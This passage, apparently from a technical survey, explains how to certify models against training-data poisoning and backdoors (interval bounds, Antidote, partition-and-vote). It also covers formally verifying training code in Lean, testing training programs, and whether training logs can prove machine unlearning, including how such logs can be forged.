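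The fourth step depends on the kind of change. If the attacker can remove n of b records, the upper bound for a parameter is the average of the b − n largest per-record upper bounds. If the attacker can edit n records, it is the total of all b per-record upper bounds and the n largest increases that an edit could cause, divided by b.

Replacement is harder to bound because a replacement record can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip every coordinate of every record's gradient to between −κ and κ, so a guarantee against replacements applies only to a learner that clips this way. Replacing one record then changes each coordinate of the batch's summed gradient by at most 2κ. With κ = 0.05, replacing 100 records in a batch of 10,000 directly shifts each coordinate of the average gradient by at most 0.001.

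In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove by induction that the enclosure is sound. The first box contains the starting parameters of every possible run. If the box before a step contains the parameters of every possible run, and the gradient bounds hold for all parameters in the box and all allowed changes to the training data, then the box after the step also contains the parameters of every possible run.

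The method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove that a stable prediction is stable. In the fourth step, for example, the bound for one parameter may come from changing records 3 and 8, and the bound for another from changing records 5 and 9. No attack with n = 2 could make both pairs of changes. The method also allows for n new records being altered in every batch. This makes the box larger than necessary for an attacker who can alter only n records in total, but the proof still covers that attacker.

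The proof rests on three assumptions about the runs on D and D′:

- The records enter training in the same order.
- The parameters start from the same values.
- The hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, are the same.

The first two assumptions amount to fixing the random bits r, so a certificate for one seed does not cover a run with another. A fixed order also means that removing a record leaves its batch one record short, while an ordinary program might reshuffle the data or fill the gap. The third assumption fails if developers choose the learning rate by trying several on the poisoned data. Sosnin and colleagues note that the assumptions can be relaxed, but this requires more computation and loosens the bounds.

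### How intervals lose precision

A model with one parameter is enough to show the main weakness of boxes. Suppose the model predicts θx, and there are two records, both with x = 1 and with labels 1 and 3. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient on a record is θ − y. If every step uses both records, η = 0.1 and θ₀ = 0, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − 0.1(θₖ − m)

where m is the average label. An attacker may move one label by up to 0.5, so m can be anything from 1.75 to 2.25.

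After one step, θ lies between 0.175 and 0.225. The exact range after two steps is 0.3325 to 0.4275, but interval arithmetic gives 0.3275 to 0.4325. This range is wider because the parameter appears twice in the update, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent. For the upper end, it starts from θ = 0.225 and subtracts a gradient computed at θ = 0.175, although θ cannot have both values at once in any run.

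This error compounds. If the range has width w before a step, its true width afterwards is 0.9w + 0.05, while interval arithmetic gives 1.1w + 0.05:

| Steps | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.797 |
| 50 | 0.497 | 58.2 |

The true width approaches 0.5. After fifty steps, θ must lie between 1.74 and 2.24, whatever the attacker does. Interval arithmetic only establishes that θ is between about −27 and 31, which isn't enough to prove that θ is positive.

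In this example, writing the update as 0.9θₖ + 0.1m solves the problem, because θₖ then appears only once. Neural networks generally have no such simple formula. More data reduces the width of the computed range but not the rate at which it grows. With 100 records, one of whose labels may move by 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a width of 1.16 after fifty steps, which is still 117 times the true width of 0.01.

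### Polytopes and mixed-integer programs

A polytope is an enclosure with flat faces, and it can record relations between parameters. Suppose two parameters can each take any value from 0 to 1, but their sum never exceeds 1. The smallest box includes the point where both equal 1, while a polytope can exclude it. Computing each face requires solving an optimisation problem.

The most precise approach describes all of training as constraints, then solves for the smallest and largest possible final value of each parameter. For each record, a variable that must be 0 or 1 indicates whether the attacker altered it, and these variables add up to at most n. Similar variables indicate which neurons are active. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers. The constraints keep θₖ the same wherever it appears and have the attacker alter the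 same records throughout training, so the bounds are exact for some losses. Finding them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Sosnin and colleagues compared these methods on a classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, where an attacker could flip one label. They added up the widths of the ten final intervals:

| Method | One step at a time | All 14 steps together |
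|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2 seconds) | – |
| Linear program | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 207.7 (157 seconds) |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 207.5 (6 minutes) | 16.6 (2.5 hours) |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 198.5 (5 minutes) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

The linear program is faster because it allows fractional changes, such as half-altering two records, and replaces products of variables with linear bounds. Most of the gain in precision comes from treating all the steps together. Even the quadratic program gives a total width of 198.5 if it keeps only a box of bounds after each step.

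Flipping one label among 128 points gives only 128 altered datasets, so Sosnin and colleagues could also train on all of them. For every parameter, some flip reached each end of the interval from the full quadratic program. The method still could not certify some points whose predictions no flip changed, because the final box contains combinations of parameter values that no dataset produces. In a case this small, retraining 128 times works better than AGT. Optimisation becomes worthwhile when the attacker can combine many changes or choose from a continuous range.

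### Results on larger tasks

The larger experiments on poisoning all used interval arithmetic. With it, a training step took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as an ordinary step on three of the four tasks, and nearly ten times as long on the fourth, which used eye scans.

The best results were for predicting household electricity use from two million records. The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, or about 650 parameters, and training made one pass through the data in batches of 10,000. The bounds on its error were informative even when an attacker could make small edits to every record. The bounds were looser for wider or deeper networks and loosened faster with a higher learning rate. Larger batches made them tighter when the number of altered records per batch stayed the same.

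For the eye scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish healthy from diseased retinas, using no scans of the rarest disease in the dataset. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and could be poisoned. If about 600 of these 3,000 scans could have false labels, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than the accuracy before the extra training. The same was true if each pixel could be changed by up to 0.02 in about 500 scans. Beyond these amounts of poisoning, the certificate could not rule out that the new data had made the model worse.

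The guarantee against backdoors, which has to cover changes to the scan being diagnosed as well as to the training data, was weaker still. Even with clean training data, changes of 0.009 per pixel to the diagnosed scan brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%. Much of this weakness therefore lies in the trained network or in the bounds on its outputs.

A third experiment retrained the last layers of a network that steers a car from camera images, on a video with difficult lighting. The guaranteed error grew with the number of steering angles an attacker could falsify, and depended strongly on how far each false angle could be from the true one.

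Simulated attacks on the electricity and eye-scan models always stayed within the computed bounds, as they must if the bounds are sound, but generally did not come close to them. This leaves open whether the bounds are too loose or the attacks were too weak. The true worst case lies between the strongest known attack and the bound.

### Earlier proofs for decision trees

Decision trees are easier to analyse because learning them involves counting rather than thousands of small numerical steps. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the learner chooses each question so that training records with the same answer have labels that are as uniform as possible. Drews and colleagues built Antidote, a tool for proving that such trees' predictions are stable even if an attacker contributed up to n of the training records. They believed that no earlier tool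 had verified resistance to data poisoning for any kind of machine learning model.

Their small example has 13 points, each black or white, and trees that ask only one question. From these points the learner asks whether x ≤ 10. Nine points satisfy this, seven of them white, so the tree classifies x = 5 as white. With up to two points removed there are 92 possible datasets. Antidote does not train 92 trees. It keeps the original points together with the number 2, the most that may be missing, and works out what this implies:

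1. The question x ≤ 10 remains a best choice, whichever two points are missing.
2. If both missing points are white, 5 of the remaining 7 points on that side are white. If both are black, all 7 are white.
3. The share of white points is therefore between 71% and 100%, so the tree always classifies x = 5 as white.

Antidote also follows only the questions that the input x would meet, which saves it from representing all possible trees in full.

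Antidote can lose precision when several questions could be the best choice. Suppose nine points remain, of which one may be missing, and the next question for the input x = 4 might be x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4. Each possibility leaves five points, of which one may be missing. If Antidote merges the two possibilities into one description, it gets all nine points, of which five may be missing. Far more datasets fit this description than can occur. Antidote can instead keep the possibilities separate, but their number may grow with every question.

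In one experiment, decision trees with two levels of questions distinguished handwritten ones from sevens with 97.6% accuracy after training on 13,007 images. Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions stable even if an attacker had contributed 64 of the training images. Each proof covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible datasets and took about 13 minutes on average. But with three levels, every attempt ran out of time when only six or seven images (0.05%) could be malicious.

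Simplifying the images to pure black and white made three levels feasible. For 64 malicious images, Antidote proved 52 predictions stable in about half a minute each when it kept the possibilities separate. Merging the possibilities took less than a second but proved only 15 stable. The unproved predictions may also be stable, since Antidote, like AGT, is sound but incomplete.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

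AGT and Antidote analyse a learner without changing it. Another approach is to change the learner so that a few bad records cannot do much harm. In a partition-and-vote defence, the developers train k models on separate parts of the data, and the models vote on the label of each input. Each record can therefore change at most one vote, as in the construction of a private learner from a replicable one. The split must ensure that altering one record affects only one part, for example by assigning patients to parts by their patient number.

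The proof works by counting votes. Suppose 20 of 25 models label a patient positive and 5 label her negative. If seven models switch to negative, the vote is still 13 to 12 for positive, so no attacker who alters up to seven records can change the diagnosis. As with forward-validation, the proof requires no assumptions about how the models work.

Voting repairs the threshold learner. If 25 threshold models vote, a point is positive when at least 13 cut-offs are at or above it, so the vote is equivalent to using the middle cut-off. False positives at 1.0 in twelve parts raise twelve cut-offs to 1.0, but the middle cut-off still comes from a part with correct labels and is at most t. The guarantee never to diagnose a healthy patient therefore holds for every dataset with up to twelve wrong records. This guarantee is a property of the new learner, so it requires no computation for a particular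 dataset.

The voting version is less accurate because each model sees less data. With 1,000 uniform records, the original learner's cut-off is on average 0.001 below t, an error of 0.1%. In the voting version, each model has 40 records and the middle cut-off is typically about 0.017 below t, an error of 1.7%.

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a defence of this kind by Levine and Feizi. The task was to recognise handwritten digits when an attacker could flip training labels. DPA trained 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours. AGT analysed a much simpler learner, a linear classifier on 32 features trained for three steps, and took a few seconds. But DPA gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. Each of its models had only 20 of the 60,000 training images on average. Even a unanimous vote of 3,000 models becomes a tie after 1,500 changes,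 so DPA can't guarantee a prediction against an attacker who controls 2.5% of the labels.

A third method in the comparison, randomised smoothing, averages predictions over random changes to the training labels. It works only for linear models and flipped labels. AGT gave better guarantees than randomised smoothing only when the number of flips was small.

These results suggest that voting is the better choice for developers who can choose their learner and can store and run many models. AGT is useful for examining a learner that they don't want to change. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two. For example, if an enclosure showed that altering up to two records in one model's part of the data couldn't change its vote, an attacker would have to alter at least three records in that part to change it.

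### The distance to large language models

In their experiment closest to a language model, Sosnin and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn each review into 768 numbers, and then used AGT to analyse the training of a small network on these numbers. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 77,000 parameters, and it was trained for three steps. The enclosures allowed them to reduce the noise that differentially private predictions need. They kept GPT-2 fixed and assumed that GPT-2's training data were harmless, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who had planted text in those data.

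By comparison, VaultGemma has a billion parameters, and its training took 100,000 steps. In the example with two records, interval arithmetic overstates the true width more than a billionfold after 220 steps. A lower learning rate slows the growth of this overestimate, but it also slows learning. An exact description of training needs a copy of every parameter for every step, or 10¹⁴ variables for VaultGemma. The program that took 54 minutes had 140 such copies. Sosnin and colleagues also had no exact description of the cross-entropy loss, which language models normally use.

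Voting does not require enclosures, but it would take a great deal of computation at this scale. If developers divided VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens among 3,000 models, each would learn from about four billion, and all 3,000 would have to run for every token of an answer. Developers could more easily fine-tune copies of one language model on separate parts of a small dataset and combine their outputs by voting. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, because text planted in the original training data would affect every copy.

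## Proofs that training code implements its algorithm

A theorem about a learning algorithm applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm. The vote among 25 threshold models withstands twelve wrong records because each record reaches only one model. If a bug sends some records to every model, a single wrong record can raise all 25 cut-offs. The clinic that runs the program then lacks the guarantee, even though the theorem is still true.

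Accuracy tests are a poor way to find such bugs, and some bugs improve accuracy. If a programmer forgets to shrink long gradients in DP-SGD, the model may well predict better, but its privacy proof no longer applies.

### Why training hides errors

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) explains why faulty training code can survive for years. When training goes badly, developers tend to suspect noisy data, an unsuitable model, a poor search strategy or rounding errors before they suspect a bug, because those problems are so common. The developers of Theano, an early deep learning library, received a report of a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. They agreed that a bug was the likely cause only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems, and in 2017 they still hadn't found it.

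An example from the same paper involves softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), which some neural networks apply to intermediate results. Its derivative is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) instead. Both expressions are always positive, so a program that minimises softplus with the wrong derivative still moves x in the right direction. At x = 0 both equal 1/2, so a test at that point passes. At x = 5 the correct value is 0.993 and the wrong one is 0.0067, which makes the steps 148 times too short. Someone watching the loss would see slow progress and probably raise the learning rate.

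### A failed proof that reveals the bug

A proof assistant is a program in which people write code, state theorems about it and construct proofs that a computer can check. Selsam and colleagues used one called Lean. The user gives commands that break a goal into simpler goals, and Lean displays what remains to be proved. A small separate program can check the finished proof, so people can trust it without following it themselves. They still have to read the theorem to make sure it states what they wanted to prove.

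For the faulty derivative, the attempt goes as follows:

1. The user states the goal that, for every x, the program's result equals the derivative of softplus at x.
2. The user tells Lean to take an arbitrary x and to replace the names of both functions by their definitions. The goal is now that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals the derivative of log(1 + eˣ).
3. Another command applies the standard rules for derivatives, which leaves 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

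This last equation is false unless x = 0, so the proof cannot be completed. The equation's right-hand side is the expression the programmer should have written. Once the code contains it, the same commands complete the proof.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues applied this method to a whole system, Certigrad, which computes gradients for models that make random choices while they run. Their main theorem is that the gradients are unbiased:

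E[gradient that the program returns] = ∇θ E[cost]

For example, let a model draw z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and let the cost be z². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. A program can estimate this gradient by writing z as θ + e, where e is random noise with mean 0, and returning 2(θ + e). When θ = 1, it returns 3 if e = 0.5 and 1 if e = −0.5, and the average over all draws is 2, the true gradient. A program that ignored the dependence of z on θ would always return 0.

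They began with a program that always returned zero, and used the unfinished proof to work out what it should return. They then wrote a faster version that reuses intermediate results, and tried to prove it equivalent to the slow one. The added code was short and simple, but they found two bugs in it while attempting the proof.

The attempts also exposed gaps in the specification. The theorem is false for some models, so it needs conditions, such as that the required derivatives exist for every outcome of the random choices. A user who wants the guarantee for a particular model must prove that the model meets these conditions. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such proofs and used it on the model in their experiment.

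To save work, the developers assumed standard facts about real numbers and integrals as axioms. This is risky because one false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, without the condition that x is not 0, the rule x/x = 1 gives 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The developers deliberately left some conditions of this kind out of their first draft. When they added the missing conditions later, the theorem needed two more conditions, but the code did not have to change.

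In a test on images of handwritten digits using two processor cores, a model trained with Certigrad reduced its loss at the same rate as the same model in TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, but Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. Most training time goes into multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does by calling Eigen, a fast but unverified library, so its speed comes largely from code that the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes that arithmetic uses exact real numbers and that the procedures for drawing basic random numbers follow the intended distributions.

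The main theorem is only about the gradient. A training loop that added the gradient to the parameters instead of subtracting it would increase the loss without contradicting the theorem.

### TorchLean and rounded numbers

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to modern neural networks. Developers usually train a network in one program and export a copy to a verification tool, but the copy may not behave exactly like the original. TorchLean uses a single description of the network, written in Lean, to run it, differentiate it and prove things about it.

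TorchLean also makes the shapes of arrays part of the language. Suppose a network gives each of ten patients a score for each of ten labels, and a programmer wants to add one correction per label. Ordinary libraries may accept code that adds one correction per patient instead, since both results are ten-by-ten tables. TorchLean requires the programmer to state how the ten corrections are expanded into a table.

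The main theorem about training is that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, returns the exact derivative of the whole network if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Backpropagation works backwards through the network's operations, and the proof has to handle values that the network uses more than once. For example, in θ · θ, each use of θ contributes θ to the derivative, and the program must add the two contributions to get 2θ. A program that overwrites one with the other wrongly returns θ. Unlike Certigrad's theorem, this one does not involve an average over random choices.

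Like Certigrad's, this proof assumes exact real numbers, and the difference between those and a computer's numbers can matter. The softplus derivative that Lean accepted, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), is almost exactly 1 at x = 100. But e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A program that computes the fraction as written in 32-bit arithmetic therefore gets infinity divided by infinity, which the hardware records as "not a number". The next SGD step puts this value into the parameters. The equivalent formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives 1.

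George and colleagues therefore describe 32-bit arithmetic in Lean in two ways. The simpler description computes the exact result of each operation and then rounds it, which suits proofs that limit accumulated error. The other reproduces the bits of each result, including infinities and "not a number". They prove that the two agree for basic arithmetic as long as every result is finite, so the proof doesn't cover failures like the one at x = 100. It is a separate assumption that a real chip behaves like either description.

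The bit-level description is also very slow to run. In one experiment, a stage of training a small controller took 0.015 seconds in the deep learning library PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, about 80,000 times as long. To run faster, TorchLean can call programs on a graphics processor. George and colleagues have not verified these programs. They state as an assumption that the programs agree with the Lean description, and developers can test this.

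Graphics processors may also add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, because the next representable number is 100,000,008. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two runs with the same data and the same random bits can therefore return different models. On such hardware the trained model isn't strictly a function A(D; r), and replicability, which requires identical models, can fail for a reason not covered by its proof.

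Rounding errors usually don't harm accuracy, but they can seriously weaken privacy, because differential privacy limits how much the probability of every possible output can differ between neighbouring datasets. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the usual way of generating one common kind of privacy noise leaves traces in the last digits of the result. Some rounded results are possible with one dataset but not with its neighbour, so an observer who sees such a result knows which of the two the program used. This can happen even though the privacy theorem rules it out, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers and the program rounds them.

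### Machine-checked learning theory

Certigrad and TorchLean establish that gradients are correct, not that the resulting model will predict well. Tassarotti and colleagues used Lean to check the PAC guarantee for the threshold learner. Their proof relies on only two facts about the algorithm, which hold for every dataset with correct labels:

- The returned cut-off is at most t.
- The returned cut-off is at least as large as every positive point.

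Both facts were easy to prove. The faulty program that starts its running maximum at the first point, whatever its label, violates the first fact, so an attempt to verify that program would fail at this stage. The rest of the proof concerns probability and applies to any other learner for which both facts hold.

The hardest part was choosing the point θ, a detail that, in their words, textbooks "either omit or get wrong". The usual proof needs an interval that ends at t and contains exactly the permitted error. Such an interval may not exist if many patients share the same level.

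Suppose a blood test reports only the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, each for 10% of patients, with t = 0.60 and a permitted error of 15%. The corrected proof takes θ = 0.5, the largest starting point for which the interval contains at least 15% of patients. If a training record falls in that interval, the cut-off is at least 0.5, so the model can mislabel only the patients at 0.6, who make up 10%.

For an arbitrary distribution, the proof must show that such a largest starting point exists. It takes starting points that approach θ from below, whose intervals all contain at least 15%, and shows that the interval starting at θ does too. A similar argument from above shows that the part of the interval beyond θ contains at most 15%. One textbook with the correct definition calls this "not hard to see". About a quarter of the Lean development proves that the probabilities are well defined, which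 most textbooks don't discuss.

The paper also shows why people must read formal statements carefully. Lean checked the formal theorem but could not check the version printed in ordinary notation, which has an off-by-one error. In the Lean code, a list with index n contains n + 1 records, so the formula for a sufficient n subtracts 1. For 5% error with 95% confidence, it correctly requires 59 records. The printed version keeps the subtraction but uses n for the number of records, so it allows 58. With 58 records and uniform levels, the failure probability is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit.

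Sonoda and colleagues later checked a more general result, the bound based on Rademacher complexity, which covers every model in a class at once. With infinitely many models, the largest gap between training error and true error may not have a well-defined probability. They solve this for classes in which the loss changes continuously with the parameters, where a countable set of parameter values that comes arbitrarily close to all the others gives the same largest gap. Cut-offs don't meet this condition, because a point's label jumps as the cut-off passes it. However, the version of their theorem for countable classes applies if the cut-offs are limited to rational numbers.

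Li and colleagues checked much of their 2026 result on learning with several labels in about 4,500 lines of Lean, without unfinished proofs or added axioms. However, the proof that their learner reaches the stated rate assumes several results from earlier papers, and its last calculation is not in Lean. Their proof that no learner can do better depends on one imported construction, which Lean verified only in the smallest case. They had to build much of the groundwork themselves because Lean's main mathematical library had no theory of VC dimension.

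None of these proofs verifies a program that a clinic could run, but the theorems help identify which code has to be correct. A bound that holds for every model in a class still applies to a model returned by a faulty training program, as long as the model belongs to the class and the program that measures its training error is correct. Likewise, a Seldonian safety test protects against bugs in the search for a candidate, but not against bugs in the test or in the code that keeps its data separate. With DP-SGD, by contrast, every step that uses the data has to be correct.

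### Tests that compare runs

Metamorphic testing checks how the results of two runs relate to each other, so testers don't need to know the right model for a dataset. It suits relational properties such as independence from the order of the records.

The faulty running-maximum program returns the wrong cut-off whenever a negative point comes first, which happens in 40% of the orders of the five records. A tester who runs it on ten random orders will almost certainly see the answers differ. The chance that all ten orders start with a positive point, which would leave the bug undetected, is 0.6%.

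Duplicating every record can reveal other mistakes. Suppose a learner should minimise the average of (θ − y)² over the records, plus a penalty θ². For two records with an average label of 3, the correct θ is 1.5, and duplicating both records doesn't change it. If the programmer adds up the losses instead of averaging them, the program returns 2 for the original records and 2.4 for the duplicated ones. A tester can detect the mistake from this difference without knowing the correct answer.

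The expected relation has to follow from the algorithm, so a tester can't require every SGD program to ignore the order of the records. A program can also pass every such test and still be wrong. The faulty softplus derivative treats all records alike, so reordering or duplicating the data wouldn't reveal it.

Other tests check the internals of a training program. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presents TheDeepChecker, which checks properties before training, while the network fits a single batch, and during full training. One check covers the initial loss. An untrained network choosing among ten labels should give each a probability of about 10%, for a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. A very different value suggests a mistake in the loss function or the initial parameters.

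*torchtest2* (2026) needs only a model and one batch of data, so developers can use it before they have written the rest of the training program. Its checks include whether parameters change after a step and whether one record in a batch affects the model's output for another. Its evaluation inserted bugs into working models to find out which bugs such tools detect.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

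People who write checks by hand have to anticipate the bug. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which infers rules from training runs known to be sound and checks new runs against them. A rule might be that the program clears old gradients before it computes new ones, or that all processors hold the same copy of a parameter.

A failure in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows why the second kind of rule is useful. Training used 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. According to Jiang and colleagues, the loss curve looked normal while copies of the weights on different processors diverged, which made the saved models invalid. The developers took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. A program that compared the copies after each training step could have alerted them as soon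 as the weights differed.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors that had not caused a crash, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. However, 20 errors are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of such errors, 18 detections would be compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%.

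The method can work on new programs because many rules carry over. Jiang and colleagues inferred rules from tutorial programs and applied them to other programs. But these rules only describe regularities in past runs, and nobody has justified them as specifications. If all the reference runs contain the same bug, TrainCheck may infer a rule from the faulty behaviour. A correct program with an unusual design may also break a rule and cause a false alarm. Because TrainCheck checks one run at a time, it cannot establish relational properties such as privacy.

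### From one processor to thousands

The threshold learner is simple enough to show how a correct algorithm can go wrong at each stage between the theorem and the machine:

| Gap | Example of a failure | What can narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm to source code | The running maximum starts at a negative point, 0.71 | A proof in Lean, or tests with reordered data |
| Real to 32-bit numbers | The computer stores a positive point at 0.60 as 0.600000024, which is above t | Proofs about rounding |
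| Source code to compiled code | The compiler removes the check of the label | Comparison with the uncompiled program |
| One processor to several | Two processors average their cut-offs, 0.15 and 0.52, instead of taking the larger | Proofs or tests that the distributed program is equivalent |
| Chip design to physical chip | A defect flips one bit, and 0.52 becomes 1.8 × 10³⁸ | Repeating the calculation on another chip |

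In the failure with two processors, the code returns a cut-off of 0.335. This is below t, so a test of whether the cut-off ever exceeds t would not detect the failure. But the cut-off is also below the positive point at 0.52, which violates the other fact in the Lean proof.

Similar problems arise when many processors share the work of training a neural network. If two processors compute average gradients of 2 and 4 on equal halves of a batch, the gradient for the batch is 3. A program that adds the two averages without dividing by 2 gets 6, which in plain SGD has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example of a program with a silent bug whose loss and gradient curves stayed close to those of a correct program for many steps. The TTrace tool therefore compares the intermediate values of a distributed program with those of a reference program. These values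 never agree exactly because the programs round differently, so the tool uses a mathematical bound on rounding errors to determine which differences indicate a bug.

Such a comparison tests only particular inputs, but a proof can cover more. In the slides *TrainVerify*, Zulkifli reports that the verification tool of that name handled plans for dividing training among as many as 8,192 processors. The tool rules out mistakes such as wrong scaling and wrong communication between processors. To keep the task manageable, it analyses smaller arrays than the real ones, which assumes that the network's operations are linear. The proof covers the plan but not the compiler or chips that carry it out.

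Compilers have received less attention than the code developers write, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). Defective chips are even harder to rule out, because no proof about a program can establish that a particular chip works. Even if every gap in the table were closed, a buyer would still need evidence that the verified program produced the model.

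## Whether a model or a training log can show how it was trained

A patient who asks a clinic to delete her record needs the same kind of evidence as the buyer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but models can memorise training records, so deleting the record from the clinic's database may not be enough. Removing a record's effect from a trained model is called machine unlearning. The patient can't watch the clinic do this, so she has to rely on evidence from the model or from a log of its training.

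### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the deleted record z. If D∖{z} is the dataset without z, the clinic replaces its model with A(D∖{z}; r). This takes a lot of computation for large networks, but training several models on separate data and having them vote reduces it. If 25 threshold models vote, the clinic has to retrain only the one that used z.

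Approximate unlearning changes the trained parameters directly to come close to the result of retraining. One method, amnesiac unlearning, stores how far each record moved the parameters during training and subtracts those movements on request. In the earlier example, SGD passed through the records x = 2, y = 3 and x = 1, y = 1, which took θ from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.32. Subtracting the first record's movement of 0.4 gives 0.92, but retraining on the second record alone leaves θ at 1. The results differ because amnesiac unlearning keeps the second step, from 1.4 to 1.32, which SGD took only because the first step had raised θ.

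Researchers have defined success in two ways. One definition looks only at the model θ:

there are a dataset D′ without z and random bits r such that A(D′; r) is close to θ

The other compares the unlearning procedure U with retraining:

for all D and all z in D: the models from U and from A(D∖{z}; r) have nearly the same distribution

The first is a model-level property, and the second is a relational property of two procedures.

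### What the threshold learner's output reveals

On the usual five records, whose two largest positive points are 0.35 and 0.52, the threshold learner returns 0.52. Deleting any record except the one at 0.52 leaves the output unchanged. If the patient at 0.35 asks for deletion, the clinic ends up with the same model whether or not it retrains, so inspecting the model cannot show whether the clinic retrained.

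The record at 0.35 had no effect on the model, so there was nothing to remove. But the first definition also lets the clinic ignore the patient at 0.52, even though retraining on the four remaining records would give a cut-off of 0.35. The clinic can keep the cut-off of 0.52 because a different dataset, with some other patient at 0.52, would have produced it. The definition requires only that such a dataset exist, so the unchanged model counts as unlearned.

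*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that unlearning in neural networks is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". Training on different datasets can produce the same parameters, so if unlearning is defined by a model's parameters, the same model can be both unlearned and not unlearned. The paper compares unlearning to differential privacy, which is also a guarantee about an algorithm rather than about one result.

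### Training logs

If the final model isn't enough, the clinic might also hand over a training log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed such a log in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it. The log contains the parameters at regular intervals, the list of records in each batch, a cryptographic fingerprint of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. To check part of the training, a verifier loads the parameters saved at one point, repeats the steps up to the next saved point, and measures the distance between the result and the parameters in the log. The check passes if this distance is at most a tolerance δ.

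The tolerance δ can't usually be zero, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. Jia and colleagues mention setting it to the average size of a few parameter updates. That may be enough for ownership disputes, but it is much too loose for unlearning. Suppose someone logs the step from θ = 1 to θ = 1.4 as an update on the record x = 1, y = 1, which would really have left θ at 1. The discrepancy is 0.4, the same size as the update, so the false entry passes.

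Such logs can be very large. With 4 bytes per parameter, one saved state of VaultGemma takes about 4 gigabytes. Saving the state after each of the 100,000 steps would take about 400 terabytes, and saving it every hundredth step would take about 4 terabytes.

To save work, the verifier in the original scheme repeats only the largest updates from each pass through the data, where a fabricated log is most likely to show errors. Even this can expose much of the dataset. If the verifier repeats 50 of the 1,000 steps in each of 20 passes, it needs to see about 64% of the records. To check a claim that a record was deleted, the verifier has to repeat all of training, since the record could have been used in any unchecked step.

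A training log also needs to account for the starting parameters. A clinic could start from its old model, train a little on the remaining data and submit an accurate log of only the second run. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting parameters either to pass a statistical test for randomness or to come with a log for the model they were taken from.

### Another dataset for the same log

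A log is forgeable if a dataset without the deleted record could have produced the same sequence of parameters, within the tolerance. In the one-parameter example, the records (x = 2, y = 3) and (x = 1, y = 3) both give a gradient of −4 at θ = 1, so either one produces the step from 1 to 1.4 exactly. The clinic could therefore claim that it had used the second record instead of the first.

Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeable logs exist for SGD with batches, for any tolerance above zero. By the law of large numbers, the average gradient of a large batch is close to the average over the whole distribution P. Two sufficiently large batches therefore produce nearly the same step, even if they have no records in common. The clinic also has an advantage over a model thief because it already has the true log and only needs an alternative explanation for the steps that used the deleted record.

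The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but the batches may have to be very large. Let σ measure how much the update varies between records. The probability that a batch of b records gives an update at least ε away from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). If σ is 0.01 and ε is one millionth, this bound is below 1 only when b exceeds 100 million.

In an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found alternative batches of 1,000 images whose updates differed from the originals by about one millionth. They took this as evidence that forging is practical. But they didn't compare this difference with the variation between honest repetitions of the same step, and a verifier's tolerance depends on that variation.

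### How hard forging is in practice

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps for four kinds of network, on images, text and tables, and measured how much honest results differed. For the digit network with batches of 100, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same model of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ between two processor models. The researchers then tested the existing forging methods on the logs.

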